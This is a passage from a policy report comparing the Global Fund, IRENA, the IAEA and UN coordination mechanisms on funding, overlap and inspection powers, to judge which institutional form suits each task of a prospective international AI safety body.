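Like energy, AI has no equivalent of UNEP, so a "UN-AI" modelled on UN-Energy would start from much the same position. UN agencies could probably set it up within a year. If two of them then gave governments conflicting advice on whether an AI model was safe to use in hospitals, UN-AI could invite both to a meeting, but it could not make either withdraw its advice.

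## Three standalone bodies for comparison: the IAEA, the Global Fund and IRENA

The faults of UNAIDS, UN-Water and UN-Energy are evidence against shared ownership only if bodies with their own board, budget and staff tend to avoid them. Three such bodies allow a rough check. The Global Fund works on the same disease as UNAIDS, IRENA works on the same subject as UN-Energy, and the IAEA carries out the kind of inspections many people want for AI. Each controls its own staff and money, so it avoids the dispute between secretariat and cosponsors that troubled UNAIDS. But the Global Fund and the IAEA were short of money in 2026, and IRENA still duplicates some of other organisations' work. All three were also set up and have lasted, so they provide little evidence about the new agencies that governments proposed but never managed to set up.

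| | Global Fund | IRENA | IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to found | 9 months, from April 2001 to January 2002 | 27 months, from April 2008 to July 2010 | More than three and a half years, from December 1953 to July 1957 |
| Budget | $12.65 billion in pledges for a three-year round | $64.8 million for 2024 and 2025 | €442 million regular budget for 2026 |
| Staff | Roughly 1,000 | 210 | Roughly 2,500 |
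| Source of money | Voluntary pledges, about a third of them from the United States | Dues and voluntary contributions | Dues and voluntary contributions |
| What it can require | Nothing of donors; recipients must keep to the terms of their grants | Dues, but no particular energy policy | Dues; states with safeguards agreements must also account for nuclear material and admit inspectors |

The founding times depend on the starting point. The table counts the Global Fund and the IAEA each from a formal public proposal, and IRENA from its first preparatory conference, by which time its supporters had campaigned for 18 years. Even so, the Global Fund opened much faster than UNAIDS, which took just over two and a half years. The Fund is a foundation under Swiss law, so no parliament had to ratify a treaty, and no existing agency had to agree to share its work.

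### The Global Fund

In early 2001 an Indian manufacturer offered HIV drugs for about $350 per patient per year, a small fraction of the usual price. Treating millions of people in poor countries now looked possible, but it would cost billions of dollars a year. UNAIDS had started with about $64 million a year and had no system for buying medicines. That April, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan called for a global fund of $7 billion to $10 billion a year.

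The idea for the Global Fund came from the UN Secretary-General, but donors set it up outside the UN. The United States in particular thought UN agencies were slow, and wanted to tie payments to results. A foundation could also give votes to charities, companies and private donors, which the UNAIDS board could not do. If the money had gone through UNAIDS, the cosponsors would have helped decide on grants that some of them hoped to receive.

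To apply for a Global Fund grant, a committee of officials, charities, patients and others in the country writes a proposal, which a panel of outside experts reviews. The Fund then signs an agreement with whoever will run the programme, usually the health ministry but sometimes a charity or UNDP. It pays in instalments and hires a local firm to check the spending and the results. If money goes missing, the Fund can stop paying, ask for the money back or choose someone else to run the programme. The UNAIDS board had far less influence over its cosponsors, which supplied most of their own HIV money.

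Donors and recipients each have ten votes on the Global Fund's board, and a decision needs two thirds of each group. NGOs and people affected by the diseases hold three of the recipients' votes. UNAIDS has a non-voting seat, as NGOs do on UNAIDS's own board.

The Fund's inspector general, who reports to the board and not to the Executive Director, found fraud in several countries' grants. After the press took up the findings in January 2011, Germany and some other donors suspended their payments. The board appointed an outside panel, which called for tighter financial controls, and the Executive Director resigned a year later. Publicity pushed governments to act, as it did at UNAIDS in 2018, but the Fund already had an official whose job was to find and report wrongdoing, while at UNAIDS that work fell largely to the staff association.

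The Fund has no country offices, so it relies on other organisations for advice. UNAIDS supplies data on the epidemic and helps governments write their proposals, while WHO's guidelines influence which treatments the grants pay for. This division of labour is sensible, but it gave the UN agencies a lot of unpaid work. The Fund also added a layer of committees by asking countries to form one for its grants, though many already had a national AIDS council. The "Three Ones" principles of the early 2000s, which called for a single coordinating authority in each country, were partly a response to this duplication.

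The Fund asked donors for $18 billion for its latest three-year round. A Global Fund paper puts pledges at $11.34 billion by the end of a summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, and a later Global Fund update puts them at $12.65 billion by the end of March 2026. The previous round raised a record $15.7 billion, according to Aidspan, so pledges fell by about a fifth. The United States pledged $4.6 billion, which Devex describes as unexpected in a year when it had dismantled much of its aid system. Other large donors pledged less than before. Britain, which co-hosted the round, cut its pledge by £150 million, according to i-Base's *Global Fund announces $11.3 billion in pledges for 8th round of funding*.

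The board responded by allocating $10.78 billion to countries, the Global Fund (2026) announced in February. The Fund is moving money towards the poorest countries with the most disease and expects middle-income countries to fund themselves sooner, according to Health Policy Watch's *Global Fund Faces $5bn Shortfall as France Slashes Support, EU Delays Pledge*.

These cuts are serious, but UNAIDS fared worse, losing more than half of its secretariat staff. Donors may find it easier to defend paying for medicines than paying for coordination. Yet the Fund also depends on a few rich governments, one of which made more than a third of the new pledges. If an AI safety body only tested models and wrote standards, donors might treat it more like UNAIDS than like the Fund.

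### IRENA

Hermann Scheer, a German member of parliament, began campaigning for an international renewable energy agency in 1990. He argued that existing agencies served other fuels. The IAEA promoted nuclear power, and the International Energy Agency (IEA), which rich oil-importing countries had set up in 1974, focused mainly on oil. Supporters of renewables also complained that the IEA kept underestimating how fast wind and solar power would grow.

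Germany eventually adopted the plan and promoted it with Denmark and Spain. They went outside the UN because a UN agency would have needed broad agreement, which oil exporters and other sceptical governments could have withheld or traded for a weaker mandate. A separate treaty needed only the states that wanted it. Seventy-five signed in Bonn in January 2009, and the United States, Britain and Japan followed that June. The treaty took effect 18 months after the Bonn signing, once 25 states had ratified it. IRENA began with a willing group, but by 2025 it had grown to 169 member countries and the EU.

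IRENA's *Medium-term Strategy 2023-2027* (2025) contains an external evaluation by a British consultancy, IOD PARC. Mark Keen, one of the three evaluators, is also named on the 2009 review of UN-Water. The evaluators read IRENA's documents, interviewed 29 people, nine of whom worked for IRENA, and sent out surveys. About a third of the members, 55% of the staff and only 22 of the 180 outside partners responded. IRENA commissioned the study, and the same firm had carried out the previous one in 2020. The findings are therefore good evidence of what members and staff think, but weaker evidence of how competitors see IRENA.

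Nearly everyone thought IRENA was still needed. They valued its data and its neutrality, and many said that its broad membership gave it a legitimacy that other energy bodies lacked. Members rated their satisfaction at 8 out of 10 on average. Staff were more critical than members about whether IRENA's activities met the needs of members and partners, giving a score of 6.0 where members gave 7.3.

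People at UNAIDS or UN-Water would have recognised some of the complaints about IRENA. Its staff described slow internal procedures and departments that worked in isolation. Several people thought IRENA was doing too many things, and some members felt it had withdrawn from work in individual countries. Members' delegates also had less technical knowledge than before, which made the meetings less useful. IRENA was losing its most experienced people because of a rule that staff must leave after a set number of years. As a single agency, it could change this rule without asking 11 others, but it had not yet done so.

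IRENA overlapped most with other bodies when it advised governments and trained officials. Interviewees named the IEA, the International Solar Alliance and the Global Green Growth Institute, an intergovernmental body that helps developing countries plan low-carbon growth. Some said the IEA occasionally published information on renewables sooner than IRENA or presented it better, even when IRENA had the more insightful data. However, members, partners and staff each gave an average score close to 8 out of 10 when asked whether IRENA's work fitted with that of other bodies.

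Finance was the most disputed subject. IRENA helps match renewable energy projects with investors, which some people thought development banks were better placed to do. By the end of 2024, one IRENA scheme had attracted 497 projects, and five of them had secured finance, totalling $84.9 million. Supporters replied that such deals take years to complete.

The evaluators could not measure IRENA's effect on the growth of renewable energy, because too many others had contributed to it. IRENA had completed or kept on track 98% of its planned activities in 2024, but its new system for measuring results still lacked baselines and targets. UNAIDS also failed to show what it had achieved. Since IRENA had the same problem as a standalone body, UNAIDS's failure is probably due more to the difficulty of measuring the effects of advice and persuasion than to its having 11 cosponsors.

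IRENA's independence has not protected it from political change. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave 66 international organisations, including IRENA and UN-Water. Devex's *Making sense of the US withdrawal from 66 international organizations* suggests the announcement may have been as much about appearances as about breaking with the international system. But IRENA has about $32 million a year, so losing one of its largest contributors is a practical problem.

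### The IAEA

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency to the UN General Assembly in December 1953. The treaty creating the IAEA took effect in July 1957, but the agency had little to inspect for several years and made its first inspection only in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway. Its main powers came later, from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has been in force since 1970 and obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA checks, known as safeguards, on all their nuclear material. The IAEA's board approved the model agreement for these checks in 1971, more than 17 years after Eisenhower's speech.

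Safeguards work much like a financial audit. A state declares what nuclear material it has and where it keeps it. Inspectors count, weigh and sample the material, and they leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone moves it between visits. If the figures do not match and the state cannot explain why, the Director General tells the 35-state Board of Governors. The board, where no member has a veto, can vote to declare the state in breach and report it to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions if none of its five permanent members vetoes them.

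This gives the IAEA much more authority than any joint programme has had. According to IAEA figures, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force in June 2025. But the obligations are unequal, because the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises, including the United States and China, choose which of their civil sites to open to inspectors. An AI agency that copied this exemption could inspect nearly every country except the United States and China, which hold most of the computing power for frontier models.

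#### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in the 1980s it let inspectors regularly visit its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They checked the reactor fuel Iraq had declared and found nothing missing. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in Iraq. They discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons, some of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

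The inspectors had followed the rules. Routine inspections covered only declared material, partly because West Germany, Japan and other countries with large civil nuclear industries had wanted to limit the cost and protect commercial secrets. AI companies would probably ask for similar limits. An inspectorate that examined only the models a company chose to declare could miss a dangerous undeclared model in the same building.

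The IAEA's members then widened its powers in stages. In 1992 the board confirmed that the agency could ask to inspect undeclared sites. North Korea refused such a request in 1993, and the board reported it to the Security Council. By the mid-1990s inspectors were also collecting dust from surfaces, because tiny traces of uranium can reveal secret enrichment.

In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, an optional further agreement. A state that signs it must report on its wider nuclear industry, including research, uranium mines and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. It must also admit inspectors to more places, usually at 24 hours' notice. By June 2025, 144 of the 191 states had a protocol in force, but Iran did not. According to the IAEA (2025), Iran applied the protocol voluntarily from 2003 to 2006 and provisionally from 2016, then stopped in February 2021.

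#### What happens when a state shuts inspectors out

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined in. By the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

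The IAEA has also lost track of 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. In June 2026 its Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the board that inspectors had been unable to verify it for almost a year (IAEA, 2026). That month France, Germany, Britain and the United States introduced another resolution (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026), but it did not get inspectors back into Iran's bombed sites. In the quarter before the board's November meeting, they worked only at the undamaged Bushehr power station (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Grossi has repeatedly said there is no technical reason to keep them out of the bombed sites.

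Iran is an unusual case because it refused inspections just after a member of the agency's board had bombed it, but the case still shows how much inspection depends on consent. The treaty and the board's resolutions could not get inspectors in, but they made it possible to say exactly what had gone unchecked and for how long, which other governments need to know when they decide how to respond. After the Hugging Face incident, no international body could provide even that information about AI.

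#### How the IAEA runs short of money

Member states must pay dues to the IAEA, and the largest payer covers about 25% of the regular budget, according to the IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025). Payment is due within 30 days of the request or on the first day of the financial year, whichever is later. In principle, mandatory dues give the IAEA the steady income that UNAIDS never had.

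Members have limited that income. IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets the regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, the same as in 2025, with €171.4 million for verification. The Director General had proposed an increase to match rising prices, but members rejected it, cutting the plan by 3.8% a year. Meanwhile, the amount of nuclear material that inspectors have to check keeps growing. In its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026), the European Union supported the flat budget "in the spirit of consensus" but warned that repeated freezes amount to real cuts and cannot continue without affecting the agency's work.

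Some members also pay late. By May 2026 they owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of the dues for 2025, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026). In June Grossi warned that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not paid by then, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

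In The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, John Carlson and John Tilemann, a former Australian diplomat who also worked for two heads of the IAEA, blame the United States and China for the agency's funding crisis. They write that the two countries account for 45% of the budget and increasingly pay late, and they call this "bullying behaviour". The only penalty is that a member more than two years behind loses its vote, so a large contributor can put pressure on the agency by withholding money for many months without consequence. The chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague has a similar problem. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that in November 2026 it was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, largely because the United States had not paid.

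Dues supplied only €423.3 million of the IAEA's €724.1 million in revenue in 2024, or 58%, according to its accounts, and much of the rest came from voluntary contributions. Carlson and Tilemann fear that governments that give extra money gain too much influence over the agency's work. The same two countries would probably be the largest contributors to an AI safety body, which would also have to report on models made by their companies. Dues would give it a legal claim to their money but would not guarantee that the money arrived in time to pay salaries.

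### Where a new body removed overlap and where it added a rival

A new body reduced overlap when governments or agencies stopped doing the work themselves, but became one more organisation in the field if they carried on.

Of the three bodies, the IAEA did the most to reduce duplication. In the 1950s the United States supplied reactors and fuel to many countries under separate agreements and sent its own inspectors to check how they were used. During the 1960s it handed most of these inspections to the IAEA, so a country with several foreign suppliers could deal with a single inspectorate. In Western Europe, however, Euratom, the European Community's nuclear body, kept its own inspectors, and both inspectorates visited some plants. In 1992 they agreed to share more of the work and equipment. National AI safety institutes could likewise transfer joint testing to a new agency, but if they all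 kept their own tests, the agency would add another set of examiners for developers to satisfy.

The IAEA's work also overlaps with that of other UN agencies. It runs a joint centre with FAO on nuclear techniques in farming, and it works with WHO on radiotherapy equipment for cancer. In both cases, each agency has knowledge the other lacks, and neither has to give the other orders.

The Global Fund pooled money from dozens of donors, so a health ministry could submit one application and report to one office. But the largest donor, the United States, also started its own HIV programme, PEPFAR, in 2003, and the World Bank kept funding HIV work. Many ministries still had to deal with several big funders, each with its own forms and deadlines, while UNAIDS tried to fit them all into one national plan.

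IRENA removed the least overlap of the three, because the IEA did not intend to give up its work on renewable energy. The two agencies signed a partnership agreement in 2012 and later shared a database of national policies, which spared governments from reporting the same laws twice. They still compete for attention. IRENA's creation also did not discourage governments from founding other bodies. The Global Green Growth Institute became an intergovernmental organisation in 2012, and India and France launched the International Solar Alliance in 2015. Like IRENA's founders, these governments wanted something that the existing bodies did not offer and found it easier to start a new one than to change them.

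## What the cases have in common and where they differ

All six bodies share their subject with other organisations and have relied on a few governments for much of their money. Most struggle to show what they have achieved. They differ mainly in whether the centre can get other organisations to change their plans.

| | Overlap of mandates | Rivalry | Steadiness of funding | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
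| UNAIDS | Written division of labour, with gaps where the lead agency has no staff | Strong, between the secretariat and the cosponsors | Voluntary; the secretariat has lost more than half its staff | Credible influence on policy; effect on infections unknown |
| UN-Water | Agencies combine their data, but in 2018 had no regularly updated map of who did what | Mild, mostly over credit | Three governments gave 99% of the core money in 2016 and 2017 | Helped win a global goal on water; little effect in countries |
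| UN-Energy | Members were still asking for a division of labour in 2025 | Little; many members did not take part | No trust fund since 2022 | Joint papers and pledges; no independent evaluation of their effect |
| Global Fund | Pools many donors' money, but the largest donor also runs its own programme | Some competition with other funders for influence in countries | Voluntary; latest pledges down by about a fifth | Can count patients, but shares the credit |
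| IRENA | Overlaps with the IEA on data and advice | Competes with the IEA for attention | Dues, but its largest gap comes from unpaid US dues | Delivers its planned work; effect on renewables unknown |
| IAEA | Took over most US inspections abroad; Euratom kept its own | Little | Dues, but frozen and often late | Verifies declared material; missed Iraq's secret programme |

Founding a standalone body reduced overlap only where others stopped doing the same work. The United States largely did so for the IAEA, but the IEA kept working on renewable energy after IRENA was founded.

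Rivalry was strongest where there was money to divide. The UNAIDS secretariat and cosponsors quarrelled over core funding, while UN-Water's members argued about whose name went on a report. UN-Energy had little rivalry, but many of its members seldom took part, so the lack of conflict is not much evidence of success.

Dues gave only limited protection against funding losses. Pledges to the Global Fund, which has no dues, fell by about a fifth between two rounds. IRENA does have dues, but its operating budget had a similar gap when the United States stopped paying. The IAEA's budget has held up better on paper, but the agency can still run short of cash.

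Results are the hardest column to compare, because it is much easier to count patients or inspections than to measure what advice achieved.

### When nobody divides the labour

UNAIDS's division of labour looks better when compared with the UN's environmental work, which had no such division. *Post-Rio+20 review of environmental governance within the United Nations system* (Inomata and Cazeau, 2014), written for the JIU, covered 28 UN organisations and 21 secretariats of environmental treaties and funds. The team held more than 80 interviews. They also asked the organisations and secretariats which of 29 subjects they worked on, and at what stage, from assessing a problem to putting a policy into practice. Twenty-five organisations and 18 treaty secretariats replied.

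More than 30 of them worked on climate change, and more than 30 on the "green economy". Desertification, small island states and the poorest countries attracted less interest. The inspectors noticed that the crowded subjects were often in the news. They found "considerable overlap" and no criteria for deciding who should do what.

These counts probably overstate the duplication. One agency can measure rainfall while another advises farmers on drought, and both will say they work on climate change. But no reliable figures showed what each organisation spent, so governments could not easily tell useful variety from waste.

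In 2008 the JIU recommended that the Secretary-General propose a clear division of labour. The agencies supported the intention but objected to a "top-down approach", and offered to coordinate by theme instead. In 2014 Inomata and Cazeau wrote that the JIU's original criticism was still valid, but they found more cooperation between pairs of agencies and among treaties on related subjects, such as hazardous chemicals.

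Environmental governance also had UNEP, the kind of coordinating body that Schubert and Gupta thought might help. The inspectors nevertheless found that UNEP had too little authority to make the treaties work together, and its money gave it little influence over the agencies. Spending on environmental protection from UNEP's funds rose from $133 million in 2006 to $216 million in 2010. Over the same years, spending on environmental projects by the organisations it was trying to coordinate (UNDP, UNICEF and the specialised agencies) grew faster, from $324 million to $800 million.

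The UNAIDS cosponsors did accept a written division of labour, and revised it when it stopped working well. Their shared budget and joint board may have made that easier. HIV is also a much narrower subject than the environment, so the comparison cannot show how much of this was due to the joint programme.

### Three explanations

#### The form of the body

Of the three cases, UN-Energy is the one that institutional form explains least well. It has almost the same design as UN-Water, but it did not acquire the permanent office, lasting trust fund and shared monitoring system that UN-Water did.

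Form does explain who can refuse a board decision. A UNAIDS cosponsor can do so because its own governing body has the last word, whereas a department of IRENA has no governing body of its own. Form also affects supervision, though less directly. The Global Fund had an inspector general reporting to its board when fraud came to light, but UNAIDS had no comparable post in 2018. UNAIDS could have created one without becoming a standalone body, but responsibility was spread among so many parties that nobody insisted on it.

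#### Money under the centre's control

The second explanation fits better if the test is whether a body can get others to change what they do. The Global Fund can stop a grant, which gives a health ministry that depends on it a strong reason to comply. UNAIDS supplied only about 13% of its cosponsors' HIV money. UN-Water and UN-Energy had almost nothing to give their members and seldom changed the members' plans.

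Even a large budget gives the centre influence over other organisations only if it supplies money they need. IRENA controls its whole budget but has no leverage over the IEA, which has its own members and income. Money does not ensure good management either. Evaluators were already criticising the UNAIDS board's weak supervision when the programme's income was at its peak.

The IAEA fits this pattern least well. States admit its inspectors because they have signed agreements that oblige them to, so the agency does not have to pay for access. None of the other five bodies can require a government to open a building to inspectors. Legal authority can therefore partly substitute for money, although Iran has shown that a government can still refuse.

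#### The will of the main donors

Donor support best explains how large the bodies became. The United States kept backing the Global Fund in 2025 while cutting much of its other aid, and UNAIDS shrank when its donors gave less. Donors interested in energy funded Sustainable Energy for All, and UN-Energy remained small.

The usual evidence that donors want a body is that they pay for it, so the explanation risks being circular. A fairer test is a case where donors said what they wanted before anyone knew the outcome. UN-Water is such a case, and it fits the explanation worst. In 2009 its donors wanted it to have more influence within countries, but in 2018 it still had little. The donors had paid for UN-Water's office, while the agencies' country work had other funders and boards.

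UN-Water has since tried again. At its March 2026 meeting, members heard about regional sessions with roughly 75 UN resident coordinators and a plan to give seed money to up to ten countries, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–26 March 2026* (2026). Donors had asked for this kind of work 17 years earlier. It is too early to judge the results.

#### How the explanations fit together

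The three causes are hard to separate because donors often choose a body's form as well as its budget. The governments that wanted the Global Fund outside the UN also gave it billions of dollars, so it had donor support, control over its money and a separate legal form from the start, while UN-Energy had none of these. Telling the causes apart would require a joint programme that controlled most of its agencies' money, or a standalone body that rich governments had neglected from the beginning, and the six include neither.

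On this evidence, form is the weakest of the three explanations. Donor support seems to determine a body's size, but whether other organisations follow its lead depends more on their need for its money or their legal duties to it. Changing the form can remove a particular veto or make supervision clearer, and this is worth doing. It will not by itself bring in money or persuade a rival organisation to give way.

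### The American withdrawals of January 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the US government to withdraw from 66 organisations. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists 35 bodies outside the UN and 31 within it. The list includes IRENA, UN-Water and UN-Energy, but not UNAIDS, the Global Fund or the IAEA.

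The order therefore tests only two of the forms directly. It names a standalone agency as well as two coordination mechanisms, so it does not single out one form. Many of the listed organisations work on climate, energy or the environment, which suggests that the administration cared more about their subject than their structure.

#### UN-Water and UN-Energy

The United States could not resign from UN-Water or UN-Energy because only UN entities are members. The order defines withdrawal from UN bodies as ending participation or funding "to the extent permitted by law". UN-Water's core donors were European and UN-Energy had no fund, so neither had much American money to lose.

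UN-Water and UN-Energy both carried on after the American withdrawal. UN-Water's meeting that March was its largest ever, with about 120 people registered to attend in person and more than 80 online. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's account of the open sessions does not mention the withdrawal. At the same meeting Kazakhstan promoted its proposal for a dedicated UN water agency, so at least one government thought a forum was not enough. UN-Energy launched its new work programme in July.

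The indirect risk is greater. The order also names the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, which provides UN-Energy's secretariat and UN-Water's secretary, and the Chief Executives Board, under which both forums operate. If cuts reached the department's staff, UN-Energy could lose much of its support without any government deciding to close it. Guterres responded that contributions to the UN's regular budget remain a legal obligation, according to the United Nations' *Statement attributable to the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General* (2026).

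#### IRENA

IRENA had more to lose. The United States had not paid its $5 million in dues for 2025 and was not expected to pay for 2026, which left a 22% shortfall in the agency's operating budget, according to Semafor's *Trump dents budget of Abu Dhabi-based renewable energy agency* (2026). An anonymous source told Semafor that the agency had stopped hiring senior staff and was filling gaps with interns and junior employees.

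IRENA's treaty gave it some protection, because a withdrawal takes effect only at the end of the year in which a member gives notice, and the member still owes that year's dues. IRENA's head, Francesco La Camera, said in January that the agency had not received formal notice and that the United States remained a full member, according to the Indonesian news agency Antara. But US payments had stopped before the order was signed, so these rules left IRENA with a claim on the United States rather than money for salaries.

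The other members had begun to prepare in 2025, when they asked IRENA's staff for a budget scenario without the American contribution. Days after the order, the agency's assembly met in Abu Dhabi with a record attendance of more than 1,500 (IRENA, 2026). By May its council was discussing a strategy for 2028 to 2032, Technical Review Middle East reported. In October Syria took part in a council meeting for the first time since joining (Hammoud, 2026). IRENA can evidently survive for a year without American money, though perhaps with less experienced staff. Semafor's reporter also thought Abu Dhabi was unlikely to let the agency fail on its own territory, an advantage another body might not have.

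#### The bodies left off the list

UNAIDS was not on the list but was still exposed through its cosponsors. The order names two of them, UN Women and the UN Population Fund, and the United States was leaving UN Women's executive board (UN Women, 2026). It was also leaving WHO (UN News, *US withdrawal from WHO ‘risks global safety’, agency says in detailed rebuttal*, 2026), which both cosponsors and administers UNAIDS. A joint programme can therefore lose support in several places at once, though a hostile donor may also spare some of its agencies.

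Formal membership is a poor guide to financial support. The aid freeze of 2025 had already hurt UNAIDS more than the withdrawals seem to have hurt IRENA or UN-Water, and a voluntary donor can stop giving without leaving any organization. The IAEA's largest contributors remained members, but the agency still had to wait for their money.

The order may not be final, because it is subject to American law and to the money Congress makes available. The office of Senator Welch, a Vermont Democrat, pointed out that a bipartisan spending agreement that month recommended continued funding for most UN organisations. Congress can provide money, but the bodies benefit only if the administration pays it out.

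Past withdrawals suggest that an organisation can survive losing a powerful member. In *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas found that an organisation is more likely to die as the share of its members who leave rises. The departure of a region's dominant power, however, was associated with survival, and many such states later returned, often after reforms. Their data end in the mid-2010s, and a single government leaving dozens of organisations on one day may have different effects, since the remaining members have to decide which to rescue first.

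### How often international organisations die

The six bodies all survive, so they provide little evidence about the chances of survival. Of 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 (39%) had ceased to exist by 2015, half of them within two decades. In 101 cases, governments kept the work going by merging the organisation with another or replacing it with a successor. Under the Secretary-General's plan for UNAIDS, other UN bodies would have taken over its expertise with a similar aim.

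Global organisations lasted longer than regional ones, and those with many members longer than those with few. Technical and scientific organisations also did well, while security organisations were more likely to disappear altogether. Causation may partly run the other way, since successful organisations attract members and failing ones lose them. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2021), in *What Kills International Organizations?*, combined statistics for 1815 to 2016 with historical case studies and found that external shocks were a leading cause of death. Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, identified 21 major organisations that had died since 1815, though major organisations died at considerably lower rates than minor ones.

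These findings apply only loosely to the six bodies. The count of 561 excludes UNAIDS, UN-Water and UN-Energy because other international organisations created them. The Global Fund doesn't fit because it is a foundation, and IRENA doesn't because it was founded after 2005. Only the IAEA fits, and it has both a technical task, which is associated with a longer life, and a security role, which is associated with a shorter one. We therefore cannot tell from these figures whether a joint programme is more or less likely to survive than an agency.

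Survival is also a low standard. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray 2018) measured the activity of international economic organisations since 1950 and found that about 52% were active, 10% were essentially dead and nearly 38% were "zombies" that still existed but did little. Organisations were more likely to stay active if their secretariats could attract talented staff and act with some independence. IRENA's pause in senior hiring is therefore a concern that outweighs the good attendance at its meetings. But independence also requires an attentive board. The UNAIDS secretariat had considerable independence before 2018, and poor supervision allowed its leaders to misuse it.

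A later paper, *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray, 2026), sorts organisations into four states: life, stagnation, change and decline. The sorting depends on whether an organisation's meetings and output are rising, steady or falling compared with its own past. By this method, UN-Energy looks stagnant for much of the 2010s, and its new work programme may be the start of change. UNAIDS is harder to place because it has shrunk sharply, which suggests decline, but its board has also given it a new design.

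Gray argues that a busy organisation may achieve little and that a dormant one can still be useful. The body that coordinated American aid to Western Europe after the Second World War lost its main purpose in the 1950s, when the aid ran out. Its members kept meeting, and in 1961 they turned it into the OECD, which took on economic policy, statistics and development aid. On this argument, a small UNAIDS hub that does much less than before could be worth keeping as long as someone still wants to use it, because governments could expand it more easily than they could recreate it. Gray also distinguishes organisations whose members will not authorise action from those that lack the capacity to act. Neither redesign nor extra money can settle a disagreement among governments. The IAEA mainly faces the first problem in Iran, and IRENA faces the second without its American dues.

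### Limits of the comparison

The six bodies are not a random sample. Three are among the UN's best-known attempts to have several agencies share a subject, and the other three offer contrasts in health, energy and inspection. All six still exist, and a joint programme that agencies discussed but never launched, or an agency that collapsed after five years, might have led to different conclusions. With three explanations and only six cases, it is also easy to find an account that fits after the fact.

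Nobody can observe what would have happened without these bodies. Comparing UNAIDS with the Global Fund, or UN-Energy with IRENA, holds the policy area roughly constant, but the two bodies in each pair have different tasks.

The amount and age of the evidence also vary. Outsiders have examined UNAIDS far more closely than UN-Energy, so some of UNAIDS's faults may look worse only because more people have looked for them. UN-Water's last full review dates from 2018, and much of what outsiders know about UN-Energy dates from 2010.

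Many of the evaluators worked for the bodies they judged, and most of the people they interviewed were staff, members or donors. Ministries that received the advice, and patients or households meant to benefit, had much less input. The reviews are also not wholly independent, because Mark Keen worked on those of UN-Water, UN-Energy and IRENA. All three describe unclear priorities and weak measures of success, which may reflect a real pattern but may also be partly due to one consultant asking similar questions.

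## Which tasks of an AI safety body suit which form

No single form suits all six tasks. A joint programme of existing agencies could help poorer states and write standards for AI in hospitals, schools and telephone networks, because the agencies already have the experts and offices to do so. Testing unreleased models and inspecting developers require secure premises and legal rights that the agencies lack, so these tasks suit a standalone body better, if states want an international body to do them.

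### How AI differs from AIDS, water and energy

A joint programme is most useful when each cosponsor brings something the others lack. On HIV, WHO had doctors, UNICEF knew about children and the World Bank had money. On AI, companies hold much of what a safety body would need, and the UN Chief Executives Board's white paper acknowledges their control over data, algorithms and computing power. If ITU, UNESCO and WHO pooled their staff, they would still have few people who could test a frontier model. This is a reason to create a new body that can hire from industry on its own terms, as Britain's AI Security Institute has done. Its chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Such hiring can create conflicts of interest, since an examiner may still own shares in a former employer or hope to go back.

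National security is also a reason to prefer a small new body. Attackers could use a test that shows how a model breaks into computer networks, so governments keep some results secret. The British institute's interim director came from GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. UNAIDS's founders, by contrast, wanted openness, with NGOs on the board and agencies reviewing one another's work. A secret test result would be more likely to leak with each additional agency that handled it. But security may also rule out both forms, because an intelligence service may refuse to share what it knows with any organisation that employs citizens of rival countries.

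The dominance of the United States and China in AI favours neither form, because neither state has to join a new body or give a joint programme access to its companies. A joint programme cosponsored by ITU, UNESCO and WHO would have the further difficulty that the United States, which has the leading AI companies, would have no vote in two of the three cosponsors. The United States has left WHO, and its withdrawal from UNESCO is due to take effect on 31 December 2026.

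Models also change within weeks, which is a problem for both forms. A joint programme cannot change its mandate until several agencies agree. A new body could take years to set up, as the IAEA did, which took more than three and a half. Once the new body existed, however, its staff could revise their tests without asking other agencies.

### Which form the evidence favours for each task

| Task | What it mainly needs | Form the evidence favours |
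|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Pooled expertise | The existing UN panel, with a small office |
| Standards for particular uses | Pooled expertise | Joint programme |
| Safety limits for frontier models | Test results, some of them secret | The body that does the testing |
| Testing of unreleased models | Access and secrecy | Small standalone body |
| Testing of released models in many languages | Local knowledge | Joint programme |
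| Incident reporting | A duty to report, and confidentiality | One organisation, new or existing |
| Help for poorer states | Staff and contacts in many countries | Joint programme, with a separate fund for equipment |
| Inspection with consequences | Legal power over states and companies | Standalone body with a treaty |

The table splits standards and testing in two because each includes work that needs secrecy and work that does not.

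### Tasks that need pooled expertise

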